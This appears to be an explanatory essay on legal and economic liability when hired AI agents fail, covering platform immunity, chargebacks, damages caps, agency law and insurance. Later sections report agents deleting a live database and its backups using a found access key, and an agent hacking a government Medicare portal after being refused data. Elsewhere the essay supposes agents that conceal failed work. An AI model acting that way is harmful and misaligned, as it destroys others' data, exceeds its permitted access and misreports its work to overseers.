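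Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars courts from treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. If the deployer's listing promised 99% accuracy and the platform left it up despite complaints, a client who sued the platform for failing to remove it would probably lose. *Holding Platforms Liable* (Hua and Spier, 2024) describes a similar case that a California court dismissed in 2009, in which users sued Google after an advertiser tricked them into buying phone services.

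The immunity covers other people's information, so it doesn't protect a platform from every claim. In *Calise v. Meta* (2024), a federal appeals court let users sue over Meta's alleged failure to keep its promise to act against scam advertisements. By the same reasoning, a marketplace could face a contract claim if it advertises "verified" agents without verifying them, or releases escrowed money against its own rules. A platform can avoid such claims by promising nothing, which gives it a reason to write terms like AgenticAiHome's.

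A separate group of cases asks whether Amazon must pay when a product from an outside seller injures someone. Under strict product liability, a business that sells a defective product owes compensation even if it was careful. Courts have disagreed about whether Amazon counts as a seller:

- In *Erie v. Amazon* (2019), a federal appeals court held that it does not.
- In *Oberdorf v. Amazon* (2019), a woman lost the sight in one eye when a ring on her dog's collar broke and the leash sprang back into her face. Nobody could find the company that had sold the collar. A panel of another federal appeals court held Amazon liable as a seller under Pennsylvania law. The full court set that decision aside and asked Pennsylvania's supreme court to interpret the state's law, but the parties settled first.
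- In *Bolger v. Amazon* (2020), a California court held that Amazon could be liable for a laptop battery that exploded. Amazon had stored and shipped the battery for a seller in Hong Kong.
- In *Loomis v. Amazon* (2021), another California court extended this to a hoverboard that an overseas seller had shipped directly, because Amazon was "instrumental" in the sale.
- Later in 2021 the Texas Supreme Court sided with Amazon because it had never owned the product in dispute.

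The California judges' reasons fit agent marketplaces well. The seller may be out of reach, while the platform takes the payment, controls the listing and can expel the seller. But the rule they applied, strict liability, probably doesn't help the client in the $400 job, because it covers products and cleaning records is a service. It also generally covers injury and damage to other property rather than purely financial loss, so the client would have trouble claiming lost sales even if a court treated the agent as a product. The client would do better with a claim that the platform broke its own promise or made a false statement about the deployer.

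US law also gives the client little help in identifying the deployer. The INFORM Consumers Act, in force since 2023, requires marketplaces to verify the identity of high-volume sellers, but it covers only those selling new consumer goods.

### What EU law adds

The Digital Services Act treats marketplaces for goods and services alike. Under Article 6, a platform is not liable for illegal material that users post if it doesn't know about the material and acts quickly once it finds out. The exemption does not cover liability under consumer law if the platform leads an average consumer to believe that it supplies the service itself or controls the supplier. A marketplace that puts its own brand on someone else's AI cleaning agent could therefore lose the exemption for consumer law claims.

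Article 30 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires a platform to collect a trader's name, address, phone number, identity document and payment account before the trader can sell to consumers. The platform must make reasonable efforts to check these details, and must show consumers the trader's name and contact details. If the same rule applied to AI agents, the client would know whom to sue.

These duties apply to marketplaces where consumers buy from traders, and small platforms are exempt. A business like the client in the $400 job benefits only if it uses a marketplace that also serves consumers.

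The EU's Platform-to-Business Regulation of 2019 protects the seller rather than the client. A platform must give reasons for suspending a deployer, and must normally give 30 days' notice before closing the deployer's account. Larger platforms must also run a free complaint system and name mediators. A deployer that loses its account over one false accusation could use these rights only if it sells to consumers through the platform, so one that cleans databases for companies could not. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed repealing the regulation, arguing that newer laws already cover much of what it regulates.

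### The economic case for making platforms pay

Neither legal system makes the marketplace repay the client just because the work was bad. The argument that it should has five steps:

1. A platform can screen deployers more cheaply than clients can, because it can test an agent once on behalf of thousands of clients.
2. It controls the money and the listings, so it can withhold payment or expel a deployer.
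3. Some deployers are judgment-proof, meaning that they can't pay what a court orders or that nobody can find them. The threat of a lawsuit doesn't deter them.
4. A platform that owes nothing earns its fee on bad jobs as well as good ones, so it has too little reason to screen.
5. Making it pay for the harm that deployers don't cover gives it that reason.

*Who Moderates the Moderators?* points out that the law often holds intermediaries responsible when they can prevent harm at the lowest cost, and that Section 230 departs from this practice. Spier and Van Loo (2024) argue that judges and lawmakers justified Section 230's immunity with outdated economics, overlooking that platforms have financial incentives to tolerate bad actors and that automated monitoring is available.

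The cost of screening depends on the work. For a few dollars, a platform could run a data-cleaning agent on a database whose duplicates it already knows and count the wrong merges. Design work would be much harder to screen, since the AI grader for the Remote Labor Index accepted nearly three times as much of one new model's work as people did. A deployer could also switch to a cheaper model after passing the test.

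To see how liability changes the platform's choice, suppose a marketplace handles 100 jobs and charges $40 for each. Ten go to bad deployers, whose work fails half the time, and 90 go to good ones, whose work fails 2% of the time. Each failure costs the client $1,000, and the deployers pay none of it. For $5 a job, the platform can identify and remove every bad deployer. It would then earn:

| | Without screening | With screening |
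|---|---|---|
| Platform owes nothing | $4,000 | $3,100 |
| Platform pays for every failure | −$2,800 | $1,300 |

Screening costs a platform $900, because it pays for the tests and gives up ten fees. A platform that owes the client nothing for failed jobs loses that money, while one that pays for failures comes out $4,100 ahead and would keep screening until the test cost $46 a job.

In Hua and Spier's formal model, whether a platform needs to screen deployers depends on how much they must pay clients for failures. Suppose good deployers spend $100 a job on computing and checks that bad ones skip, and every deployer must pay the client w for each failure. Bad deployers save the $100 but fail 48 percentage points more often, so both types earn the same when 0.48w = 100, or w is about $208. If deployers pay more than this, bad ones earn less per job than good ones, and the platform can drive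 them out by raising its fee. If deployers pay less, a higher fee drives out the good ones first, so the platform has to screen for bad ones itself. A deployer known only by a wallet address pays nothing unless the platform holds its money.

Hua and Spier conclude that platform liability is unnecessary if deployers can cover the harm in full. If clients can observe how well a platform screens, and take all the possible harm into account, the platform already has a reason to screen because clients will pay less on a risky site. But if clients can't see the screening, some platform liability helps even when they understand the risks. Agent marketplaces seem closer to this last case, since a client typically sees star ratings and a badge.

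Even then, the best amount can be less than the full loss. If clients ignore the risk, their formula gives $800 per failure with the numbers above, rather than the full $1,000. A platform that paid the full $1,000 would spend too much on screening, because it would not count the earnings lost by the deployers it excludes.

### Higher fees, fewer newcomers and careless clients

Platforms would pass much of the cost on through higher fees. In the example, the marketplace would have to raise its fee from $40 to $70 to earn $4,000 again. But it would now cover the failures that had been costing clients an average of $68 a job, so clients and good deployers together would still be better off. That gain depends on accurate, cheap screening. Without screening, the fee would have to rise to $108, an increase equal to the $68 in losses it covered.

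Higher fees can also discourage innovation. *Platform Liability and Innovation*, by Madio, Lefouili and Jeon, studies platforms that list products infringing other companies' intellectual property. It finds that making the platform liable can reduce brand owners' innovation if the platform responds by raising its commission. A deployer that has spent money on a better agent could likewise lose the return to a higher commission.

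Screening may exclude good deployers that have no record yet. Hua and Spier consider a platform that sometimes blocks safe sellers by mistake, and find that such mistakes, if anything, raise the best level of liability. The platform loses a fee whenever it blocks a safe seller, so it already has a reason to screen too little. This partly answers the objection, but their model doesn't count what a newcomer might contribute after a few years of practice. A platform could admit newcomers to small jobs and hold their payments longer.

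Clients may also become careless if someone else pays for failures. Hua and Spier describe a 2022 model by Yasui in which platform liability makes buyers care less about a seller's safety, which weakens the seller's reason to build a reputation. The client in the $400 job could have kept a backup and checked a sample of 100 records with little effort. A sensible liability rule would preserve clients' reason to take such precautions, perhaps by making them bear the first 20% of any loss.

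Lefouili and Madio (2022), in *The economics of platform liability*, weigh such unintended effects against the intended ones. No agent marketplace seems to have published the failure rates and screening costs needed to tell which effects matter most for agents' work. The theory most strongly supports making platforms liable for the price of the job when deployers are anonymous. It gives less support to liability for the $30,000, which depends on how the client used the file and which the platform could neither see nor limit.

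### Platforms that run the agent, set its price or judge the work

The more a platform does beyond introducing the two sides, the stronger the case for holding it liable. A platform that runs the cleaning agent and collects the $400 is the deployer, so it owes the client the work. Section 230 is a poor defense because it does not protect a company from responsibility for information it helped create.

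Setting the price is weaker evidence. In 2017 the EU's highest court held that Uber provided a transport service, not just an introduction, partly because it set the maximum fare and had decisive influence over drivers' conditions. Two years later it held that Airbnb was an intermediary, in part because hosts set their own rents. These cases decided which regulations applied, not who pays for a bad ride or a dirty apartment, but their test of control is sensible. A marketplace that sets the price at $400 and chooses the agent has made two decisions the client would normally make, so it is reasonable to expect it to refund the price if the agent fails.

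A platform that judges the work should at least follow its own procedure. If it promises to check 100 merges, checks none and releases the payment, it should repay the client. Making it pay for every honest mistake would be unwise, because it could avoid that liability by refusing to judge, leaving the client with an evaluator that has fewer assets or with no evaluator.

### Chargebacks

Card networks already impose a liability close to the one marketplaces disclaim. A client that paid by card can ask its bank to reverse the payment (a chargeback) if the service was not as described. Visa classifies this complaint under code 13.3 and Mastercard under code 4853.

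The client must normally try to settle with the seller before complaining to its bank. If the bank accepts the complaint, it credits the client and recovers the money through the seller's bank. The seller can contest this with evidence such as the order, the delivery record and its refund policy. If the two banks still disagree, the network can decide, for a fee that can easily exceed $400.

The client generally has 120 days to dispute the payment with its bank, usually counted from the payment or the delivery. If the agent delivered the cleaned file on May 3, the client could file until about August 31. Upwork would treat the file as approved after May 17. If the client discovered the wrong merges in July, when customers began to leave, it would be too late for Upwork's review but could still file with its bank.

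US law also gives consumers the right to dispute a credit-card charge for services they did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed. They must write to the bank within 60 days of the first statement showing the charge. The official interpretation excludes complaints about the quality of services the consumer accepted, and the right doesn't cover business purchases. The client in the $400 job has to rely on the network's rules instead.

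The loss from a chargeback usually falls on whoever charged the card. If a marketplace takes the payment itself, the platform often bears the loss and must try to recover $400 from the deployer. The card network's rule can make a platform liable despite its own terms. This may be why Upwork, according to ConductAtlas, forbids clients to start chargebacks over fees charged under its terms. A bank can still open a dispute, but a client that pursues one may lose its Upwork account.

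Card networks also penalize sellers with too many disputes. *AI Agent Chargeback Liability* (2026), a guide from Chargeflow, which helps merchants fight chargebacks, gives Visa's usual threshold as fraud reports and disputes equal to 1.5% of online card sales, with a minimum of 1,500 in a month. A marketplace with 100,000 online card sales a month would meet both conditions at 1,500 reports and disputes. Most individual deployers are too small to trigger the rule, so the pressure to remove bad agents falls mainly on large platforms, which is consistent with the economic argument.

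Chargebacks are less reliable when the complaint is about quality. A bank employee can check whether a file arrived but may struggle to tell whether two John Smiths are the same person. The client also posts no bond, so, as calculated earlier, a false complaint about the $400 job is profitable unless decisions are right at least 95% of the time. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) warns merchants that consumers who simply dislike what an agent bought have a reason to present the problem as a failure of delivery.

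### When the client's own agent pays by card

New rules cover agents as buyers. The card networks needed a way to tell a customer's agent from a thief's bot, because online card security relies on signs of a human, such as typing rhythm or the entry of a code sent by text message. In October 2025 Visa launched a protocol that has agents sign their requests to merchants. In April 2026 it added agents' purchases to its rulebook. FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer* explains that the rules require identity checks and a substitute card number, called a token.

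Rule 4.1.23.10 of Visa's October 2026 rulebook makes the cardholder responsible for anything a registered agent provider does, including placing a mistaken order, as if the cardholder had made the payment. The provider must buy only within criteria the cardholder set and keep an order confirmation available for at least 120 days. Chargeflow notes that Visa created no separate procedure for disputes over agents' purchases.

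Mastercard's public transaction rules did not mention agents when FBT Gibbons compared the two networks. Mastercard works through separate programs, including Verifiable Intent, which it announced in March 2026. PYMNTS's *Mastercard Unveils Open Standard to Verify AI Agent Transactions* describes this program as a tamper-resistant record linking a consumer's identity, instructions and purchase. American Express went further in April, promising to protect eligible cardholders from charges caused by a registered agent's mistake, but it has not said whether merchants will bear the cost.

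Suppose the client's agent hired the cleaner with a Visa card. The client can no longer easily claim that it never approved the order, but it can still dispute the quality of the cleaning, because being responsible for an order doesn't mean accepting defective work.

The client is in a weaker position if its own agent caused the problem. If the client told its agent to have duplicate customers removed, and the agent ordered a file in which no two rows share a name, the cleaner may have delivered what the agent ordered. The cleaner could then win the dispute by showing the order. TinyFish's *When the First Agent Purchase Gets Disputed* points out that the dispute system doesn't yet collect evidence of how an agent interpreted its user's request. The client's remaining claim would be against the provider of its buying agent. Goodwin notes that following the network's rules does not shield providers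 from such claims.

Worldpay's *Agentic commerce liability is still being written* describes the division of losses among merchants, banks and agent platforms as largely unresolved, except in cases of plain fraud. Deployers that take card payments should therefore keep a record of each order and proof of what they delivered.

### Stablecoin payments

If the client's agent had paid the $400 in stablecoins through x402, the payment would have settled at once, and the client would have had no bank to complain to. FBT Gibbons says that x402 gives neither side a right to reverse a payment. Companies that issue stablecoins can often freeze them, but they usually do so at the request of a court or the police, who are unlikely to make such a request over 1,500 wrong merges. The GENIUS Act, the 2025 US stablecoin law, regulates issuers' reserves and redemptions but gives buyers no right to dispute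 a purchase.

Final payment protects deployers from dishonest clients who would keep the file and take back the money four months later. It is also cheaper than card payment. At a typical card rate of 2.9% plus 30 cents, the deployer would pay $11.90 to receive $400. On a two-cent purchase, the fixed 30 cents alone would be 15 times the price, so ordinary card payments, with their right to a chargeback, don't suit the smallest jobs. In June, Mastercard (2026) announced Agent Pay for Machines for very small, rapid payments between agents.

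Stablecoin escrow restores some protection because the program can return the $400 until someone approves the work, but a card gives the client longer to dispute the payment. If the client thinks there is a 10% chance of bad work that it would notice only after the escrow had paid out, and a 60% chance of then winning a chargeback, the right to a chargeback is worth $24 on the $400 job. That client should prefer to pay by card even if the deployer adds the whole $11.90 card fee to its price.

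## Who pays for losses larger than the price

A refund does not cover the client's $30,000 in lost sales. To recover any of that, the client has to claim damages from the deployer or someone else involved in the job.

The claim will probably be for less than $30,000. Contract damages are meant to put the client where it would have been if the deployer had kept its promise, so a court counts lost profit rather than lost sales. If the client would have spent $18,000 on stock and delivery to make those sales, it lost $12,000. The client also has to prove with reasonable certainty that the wrong merges drove the customers away. It can't recover losses it could reasonably have avoided, such as those from using the file for another month after finding the errors.

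### Losses a deployer should expect

Contract law limits damages to losses the parties could foresee when they made the deal. The rule comes from *Hadley v. Baxendale* (1854), an English case that US courts also follow. A mill's crankshaft broke, and a carrier delivered it late to the engineers who needed it as a pattern for a new one. The miller sued for the profits he lost while the mill stood idle. The court refused to award them because the carrier had no reason to think the mill lacked a spare.

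A contractor is liable for the losses that ordinarily follow from its breach, and for unusual losses only if it knew what made them likely. In *Victoria Laundry v. Newman* (1949), a laundry whose boiler arrived five months late could claim its ordinary lost profits, but not the profits from exceptionally lucrative dyeing contracts that the supplier knew nothing about.

A deployer that cleans customer databases knows that clients use them to sell, so it should expect bad merges to lose the client some sales. Suppose $8,000 of the client's $12,000 in lost profit came from one large customer whose renewal notice went to the wrong address. The client could probably claim that $8,000 only if it had mentioned the renewal in the brief. The mention might count even if only software read the brief. Under section 15 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a party can receive an electronic message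 without any individual knowing it arrived. A court would still have to decide whether receiving the message made the deployer aware of the risk.

The low price also hurts the client's case, because the lost profit is 30 times as large. Under section 351 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* (1981), a court can refuse to award even foreseeable lost profits if the award would be disproportionate. The section's comments list an extreme gap between the loss and the price as one sign that the parties did not expect the contractor to bear the risk.

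### Caps on liability

Liability caps in software companies' terms usually override these rules. OpenAI's consumer terms have in recent years limited its liability to $100 or what the user paid over the past 12 months, whichever is more. Anthropic's commercial terms have limited each side's liability to 12 months' fees and excluded liability for lost profits and lost data.

These caps can leave the deployer with most of the bill. Suppose the deployer spent $5,000 over the year on a developer's model and owes the client $12,000 for the bad merges. Even if the model caused them, the deployer could recover at most $5,000 from the developer, and perhaps nothing, because the client's loss consists of lost profits. A sensible deployer will therefore cap its own liability, perhaps at the $400 price. A marketplace bidder that publishes no terms has no cap unless the platform's rules set one.

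Courts usually enforce liability caps between businesses, but they rejected one in *St Albans v. ICL* (1996). An error in ICL's software overstated an English district's population, so the council set a local tax too low and lost more than £1 million. The contract limited ICL's liability to £100,000. The courts found that limit unreasonable under a statute on unfair contract terms, partly because ICL had £50 million of insurance. A one-person deployer that charged $400 and had no insurance would have a much better argument for its cap.

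Many US states also refuse to enforce a contractor's liability cap for losses caused by its gross negligence. A deployer might therefore lose its cap if it kept selling its agent's services while knowing that the agent hid failed work.

### Claims outside the contract

Tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as negligence, lets people bring claims without a contract. It gives limited help to the client in the $400 job because most US states follow the economic loss rule, which restricts negligence claims for purely financial loss, especially when the two sides have a contract that could have addressed it.

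Tort law matters more to strangers whom an agent harms, because they never agreed to the deployer's cap on liability. Contracts between businesses and their vendors do not bind consumers or regulators either, the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit points out, according to PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026). The main disagreement is over who should answer to these people, and for what.

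### Is a deployer like an employer?

Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for harm that its staff wrongfully cause in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. The usual justification is that the employer profits from the work, controls how staff do it and can spread the cost over many customers. The same is true of a deployer and its agent. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the legal test as control over how the work is done, not only over the result. A deployer seems to meet this test because it writes the agent's instructions, chooses its tools and can stop it midway.

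One objection is that software is not a legal person, so it cannot commit a wrong that someone else could be liable for. The computer scientist Mark Riedl and the law professor Deven Desai add in *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) that a human agent agrees to work under the principal's control and owes the principal loyalty, while software does not agree to anything. This is a good reason not to apply all of agency law to AI, but consent mainly explains the agent's duties to its principal. A stranger who loses money needs protection whether or not the agent consented, and Riedl and Desai regard protecting third parties as a central part of agency law that computer scientists have neglected.

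In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), the legal scholar Noam Kolt finds agency law useful for describing the problems, such as an agent that knows more than its principal or hands work to others. But he doubts that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work on systems that act very fast and make decisions nobody can interpret. If he is right, a rule that depends on the deployer watching every step will often fail.

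*How to Count AIs* (2026) raises a different objection, that making a human pay deters nothing if that human could not practically have prevented the harm. But liability also affects how many jobs people give to agents. Suppose one job in 100 does $30,000 of unpreventable harm to a stranger, an average of $300 a job. A deployer that must pay for this harm will charge about $700 instead of $400, and a client who values the work at $500 won't buy it. If the deployer owes nothing, the client will buy it, and the average job will cost $200 more in total, including the harm, than it is worth.

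Others would compare the agent to an independent contractor. Someone who hires a contractor is usually not liable for the contractor's wrongs, but must choose and supervise the contractor with reasonable care. On this view, a deployer should pay only if it picked a bad model, skipped testing or ignored warnings, because it cannot dictate how the model reasons.

The analogy has a serious weakness. Someone harmed by an independent contractor can sue the contractor, but an AI agent owns nothing, so if its deployer was careful, the victim would get no money from either the agent or the deployer. Supporters can reply that human contractors go bankrupt too and that the victim could sue the developer, but the developer's liability is uncertain, and the deployer has the kind of control over the agent that usually makes someone an employer. A client that orders a research report and leaves the method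 to the deployer is more like someone who hires an independent contractor, and should not normally pay for harm the deployer's agent does to third parties.

### Judging the agent by an objective standard

Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, two Yale law professors, base their view on something that AI agents lack. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, argue as follows:

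1. Many legal rules make liability depend on what someone intended.
2. Current AI agents do not have intentions as humans do, so those rules could excuse anyone who acts through one.
3. The law asks about a person's actual state of mind mainly to protect human freedom, for example so that speakers don't censor themselves. A program has no such freedom to protect.
4. So the law should judge AI agents by an objective standard, usually reasonable care, and hold the people and companies behind them responsible.

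They add that nobody should owe less care because they replaced a human with an AI. If a job calls for more than reasonable care from a human, as a trustee's does, the same standard should apply when an AI does it.

Ayres and Balkin apply objective standards both to the agent's behavior and to the care that people take in designing, training and using it. It is unclear which standard would decide the $400 job, where the two could give different results. The agent's behavior fell short, because a careful human would have left doubtful pairs of records for the client. But the deployer may have been careful, having tested the agent on 10,000 records and found almost no errors. If a court looks only at the deployer's care, the client loses. The principle that replacing a human should not reduce anyone's duty supports looking at the agent's behavior, since an employer would have been liable for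 a human employee's mistake despite careful training.

In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) dispute the view that the law should treat agents as lacking intentions, citing experiments in which autonomous agents persisted in goals and formed strategies. They propose factors for deciding when a particular legal rule should treat an AI's conduct as intentional, without making the AI a legal person. Their position is closer in practice to Ayres and Balkin's than it looks, because Ayres and Balkin would let the law presume that an AI intends the foreseeable consequences of its actions. The disagreement matters most for wrongs that require intent, such as fraud, and hardly at all for a careless merge.

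### The developer and its product

The case for making the developer pay is that it trained the model, knows the test results and can fix a fault once for thousands of deployers. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes two legal routes that scholars have suggested. A court could hold the developer liable for a defective design, or make it give up profits it earned unjustly at others' expense. The second route would recover little of the client's loss here, because the developer may have earned only $20 from the job.

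Developers can object that the deployer chose the task, tools and permissions, and that the same model cleans other databases without trouble. This objection is fair when the deployer used the model carelessly, but weaker if the model habitually conceals failed work, since that fault would arise in any job. Ayres and Balkin would divide responsibility by role among the company that trained the model, the one that adapted it and the one that offered it as a service.

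In the EU, a revised Product Liability Directive makes producers liable for defective software, including AI, without proof of carelessness. Member states have until December 9, 2026 to put it into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. As *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* explains, the directive covers defects that arise from a system's learning after deployment. It also requires courts to presume a defect if the victim shows damage and the defendant withholds technical evidence that the court ordered it to produce.

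The directive would not help the client with the bad merges. Only individuals can claim under it, and it covers neither lost profit alone nor data used for professional purposes. A parent whose AI agent deleted the family's photo archive could use it to claim the cost of recovering the photos.

The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, came closer to addressing the client's problem. It would have helped people and companies sue over a defendant's fault by making courts presume, in some cases, that the fault caused what the AI did. But it would not have covered claims for breach of contract, and whether lost profits counted as damage would have depended on national law. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

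### The client's share

The client may have contributed to its own loss, because it wrote the brief and decided how much access to give the agent. Full compensation would give it less reason to be careful about either.

The client can reply that it hired a contractor because it lacked the expertise, and that it could not know how this agent would fail. A deployer knows what access its agent needs and can refuse to start until the client has a backup. This argument seems right for unusual failures but is less persuasive when the client ignored a clear warning to back up its data.

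When the client is partly at fault, US tort law divides the loss. If a court found the client 40% at fault for a $50,000 loss, the client would recover $30,000. In most states, a client that bears more than half the fault recovers nothing. Contract law generally does not divide the loss this way, but the client's conduct still matters. If the client's brief was bad, the deployer may have done what it promised. If the deployer did breach the contract, the client cannot claim losses that it could reasonably have avoided afterward.

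### What one statute and one case add

California's AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Air Canada made a similar argument about its chatbot. AB 316 does not create a new claim, and a defendant can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that something else caused it or that someone else was partly at fault. The statute also doesn't remove liability caps from contracts.

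*Mobley v. Workday* concerns whether a vendor can be directly liable to people who are not its customers. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's software to screen applicants, and all of them rejected him. He sued Workday for discrimination based on race, age and disability. In July 2024 a federal court in California let claims proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent because they had delegated part of the hiring decision to it.

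The court's theory of agency concerned Workday, the company that sold the screening tool. PYMNTS describes the tool itself as the agent, but the case does not make software a legal agent. The case also depends on discrimination statutes that expressly cover an employer's agents, and a client with lost sales has no equivalent statute. The court's reasoning might still help other outsiders argue that a vendor should be responsible for a task it took over.

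### Refunds through a regulator

A regulator can sometimes recover money for many small clients at once. In August 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission sued Air AI, a company that sold conversational AI as a replacement for human sales and customer service staff. The commission accused the company of deceiving small businesses and would-be entrepreneurs about what they would earn and whether they could get refunds. Some buyers lost as much as $250,000.

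The legal basis of the complaint affects whether buyers can get money back. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the US Supreme Court ruled that the FTC could not obtain refunds through its usual power to sue for injunctions. The FTC can still seek refunds in court when a seller breaks one of its specific rules. The Air AI complaint alleged violations of its telemarketing and business opportunity rules as well as the general ban on deception.

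The commission does not take up individual disputes, so it would not pursue a $400 refund or damages for one client's lost sales. An honest deployer whose agent makes bad merges has not deceived anyone. If a deployer sold thousands of jobs on a false claim of 99% accuracy, the commission might act, but refunds would be harder to get unless the claim also broke a specific rule.

### Two accidents

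On April 25, 2026, Jer Crane, the founder of the start-up PocketOS, described how an AI agent had deleted three months of customer data in nine seconds. The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus. *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026) reports that it found an access key in the company's code, used the key to reach the live database, and deleted the backups as well. Crane blamed the vendors, while many people online blamed him, according to *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* (Baba Aissa, 2026).

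In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent harmed a third party while researching medical spending for the company. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency, then hacked a Medicare statistics portal run by another, Services Australia, and retrieved public and non-public data. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records.

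Neither accident involved an outside deployer working for a paying client. Suppose that a client had hired an agent for each job. The five positions would then lead to these results:

| Position | The agent deletes the client's live database | The agent breaks into a stranger's system |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer answers as an employer | Deployer pays, up to any cap | Deployer pays, if the break-in was an attempt to do the job |
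| Deployer answers for careless choice and supervision | Deployer pays if, for example, the agent could delete data without confirmation | Deployer pays if, for example, nobody monitored the agent's internet access |
| Objective standard for the agent's behavior | Deployer pays, because a careful person would have checked first | Deployer pays, because a careful researcher would not have broken in |
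| Developer answers for a defect | Developer pays if a safer design was practical and the court treats data as property | Developer pays if the model lacked practical safeguards and the harm was more than financial |
| Client shares the loss | Client bears part if it gave too much access or kept no separate backup | Client pays only if it encouraged the break-in or supplied the means |

For the deletion, the deployer should normally pay first because it can insist on limited access before the agent starts. A client that demanded full access against the deployer's advice should bear part of the loss. Access matters more than the agent's apparent good intentions. In July 2026, the Russian site SecurityLab described another case, in which Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and admitted fault. Backups restored only part of the data. A separate login without permission to delete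 could have protected the database despite the agent's mistake.

PocketOS was using the agent itself, so it was both the client and the deployer. Its customers would seek compensation from it first. PocketOS could then try to recover from its vendors, but their liability caps would limit the amount, and it would face questions about why a powerful key was in its code.

An employer would generally be liable if an employee hacked a website to finish an assigned report, because the employee was trying to serve the employer. The same reasoning seems to apply to an AI agent. A client's permission would not excuse the hacking. In March 2026 a federal court blocked Perplexity's shopping agent from logging in to users' Amazon accounts because Amazon had not agreed, even though the users had asked it to log in. The case is on appeal, PYMNTS reports.

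Criminal law fits worse because hacking offenses usually require intent. The Australian lawyer Blaine Hattie explains in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026) that an agent cannot legally hold intent or knowledge, so a prosecutor must prove them against the person or company that deployed it. ABC News' *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (2026) reports that US experts expect similar difficulty. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill to extend the main US hacking law to operators of AI agents, according to *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026).

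Australia is considering an offense that would not depend on the agent's intent. It would punish a company that develops a harmful model and "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). This resembles the negligence position, but it targets the developer and would not by itself compensate the victim.

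In a civil claim, the deployer's best argument may be that nobody could have foreseen the break-in, but this has been harder to argue since OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all disclosed similar incidents in 2026. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, a paper on personal injuries, argues that a developer should not escape liability just because the exact path to the harm was new or obscure. Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, compares the companies to a tiger's owner who leaves the cage unlocked. A tiger's owner is generally liable for the injuries it causes even if the cage was locked, so the comparison may be harsher than he intends.

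Courts have little experience with these claims. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that by late September, OpenAI faced a lawsuit over its agents' attacks, and Anthropic was warning that liability for autonomous AI remained an open legal question.

An outsider whose system is broken into by an agent also has to find out whose agent it was. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a review of billions of agent runs and emailed Services Australia 83 days after the breach. A small deployer might not keep such records, and it would have a financial reason to stay silent about a break-in that nobody else could trace to it.

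## Bonds, insurance and reputation

A client can win a judgment for its whole $30,000 and collect nothing because the deployer has no money. Being judgment-proof also affects how a deployer works before anyone sues. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. That person can't lose more than $30,000, so they treat a $100,000 liability as if it were $30,000. They take too little care and accept risky work that they would refuse if they had to pay for all the harm.

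Suppose one data-cleaning job in 200 causes a $30,000 loss, an average of $150 a job. For $40, the deployer could have someone check 100 records before delivery, which has about a 95% chance of catching a 3% error rate and would prevent about $142 of expected harm. But a deployer with only $2,000 can't pay more than that for any loss, so it expects to pay $10 a job without the check and 50 cents with it. It skips the check because spending $40 would save it only $9.50.

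Shavell finds the problem milder when people are liable only for carelessness, since a careful deployer then owes nothing. Here the check would save the deployer the full $10, still far less than $40.

### Bonds against further loss

Bonds in escrow schemes mainly discourage false claims, while a performance bond is meant to compensate the client if the contractor fails. A $100 bond would leave $29,900 of the client's loss uncovered. It would also do little to make an anonymous deployer more careful, because if the bond is all the deployer can lose, spending $40 on the check would reduce its losses by only about 48 cents a job.

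A $30,000 bond would cover the loss but shut out most deployers, because a deployer doing ten jobs at once would have to lock up $300,000. The client may also need months to discover the loss, and at 10% interest, tying up $30,000 for 120 days costs about $986, more than twice the price of the job.

Shavell (2005) shows in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that the best asset requirement is always lower than the possible harm. Someone with $29,000 at stake is nearly as careful as someone with $30,000, so excluding the person with $29,000 prevents little harm and loses some worthwhile work.

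Builders avoid tying up their own cash by buying performance bonds from a surety company, which pays the client if the builder fails and then tries to recover the money from the builder. These bonds usually pay no more than the contract price. On the data-cleaning job, the limit would be $400, enough to redo the work if the client has a backup.

### What insurance should cost

Insurance can cover a $30,000 loss without anyone locking up $30,000. If one job in 200 leads to such a loss, the fair premium (the insurer's average payout per job) is $150, or 37.5% of the job's price. The insurer then adds its costs and profit.

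The deployer with $2,000 has no financial reason to buy this policy. It would pay $150 to avoid an expected cost of $10, and most of the premium would cover losses that would otherwise fall on the client. Shavell predicts that people with few assets will often go uninsured for this reason. The client, the marketplace or the law would have to require the deployer to buy it.

Required insurance can also give the deployer a reason to make the missing check. If the insurer can verify that the deployer checks 100 records before each delivery, the fair premium falls from $150 to about $7.50. The deployer then saves about $142.50 in premium by spending $40 on the check. If the insurer can't verify the check, the premium stays at $150 either way, and an insured deployer has even less reason to check than an uninsured one. Shavell concludes that compulsory insurance may then be worse than an asset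 requirement.

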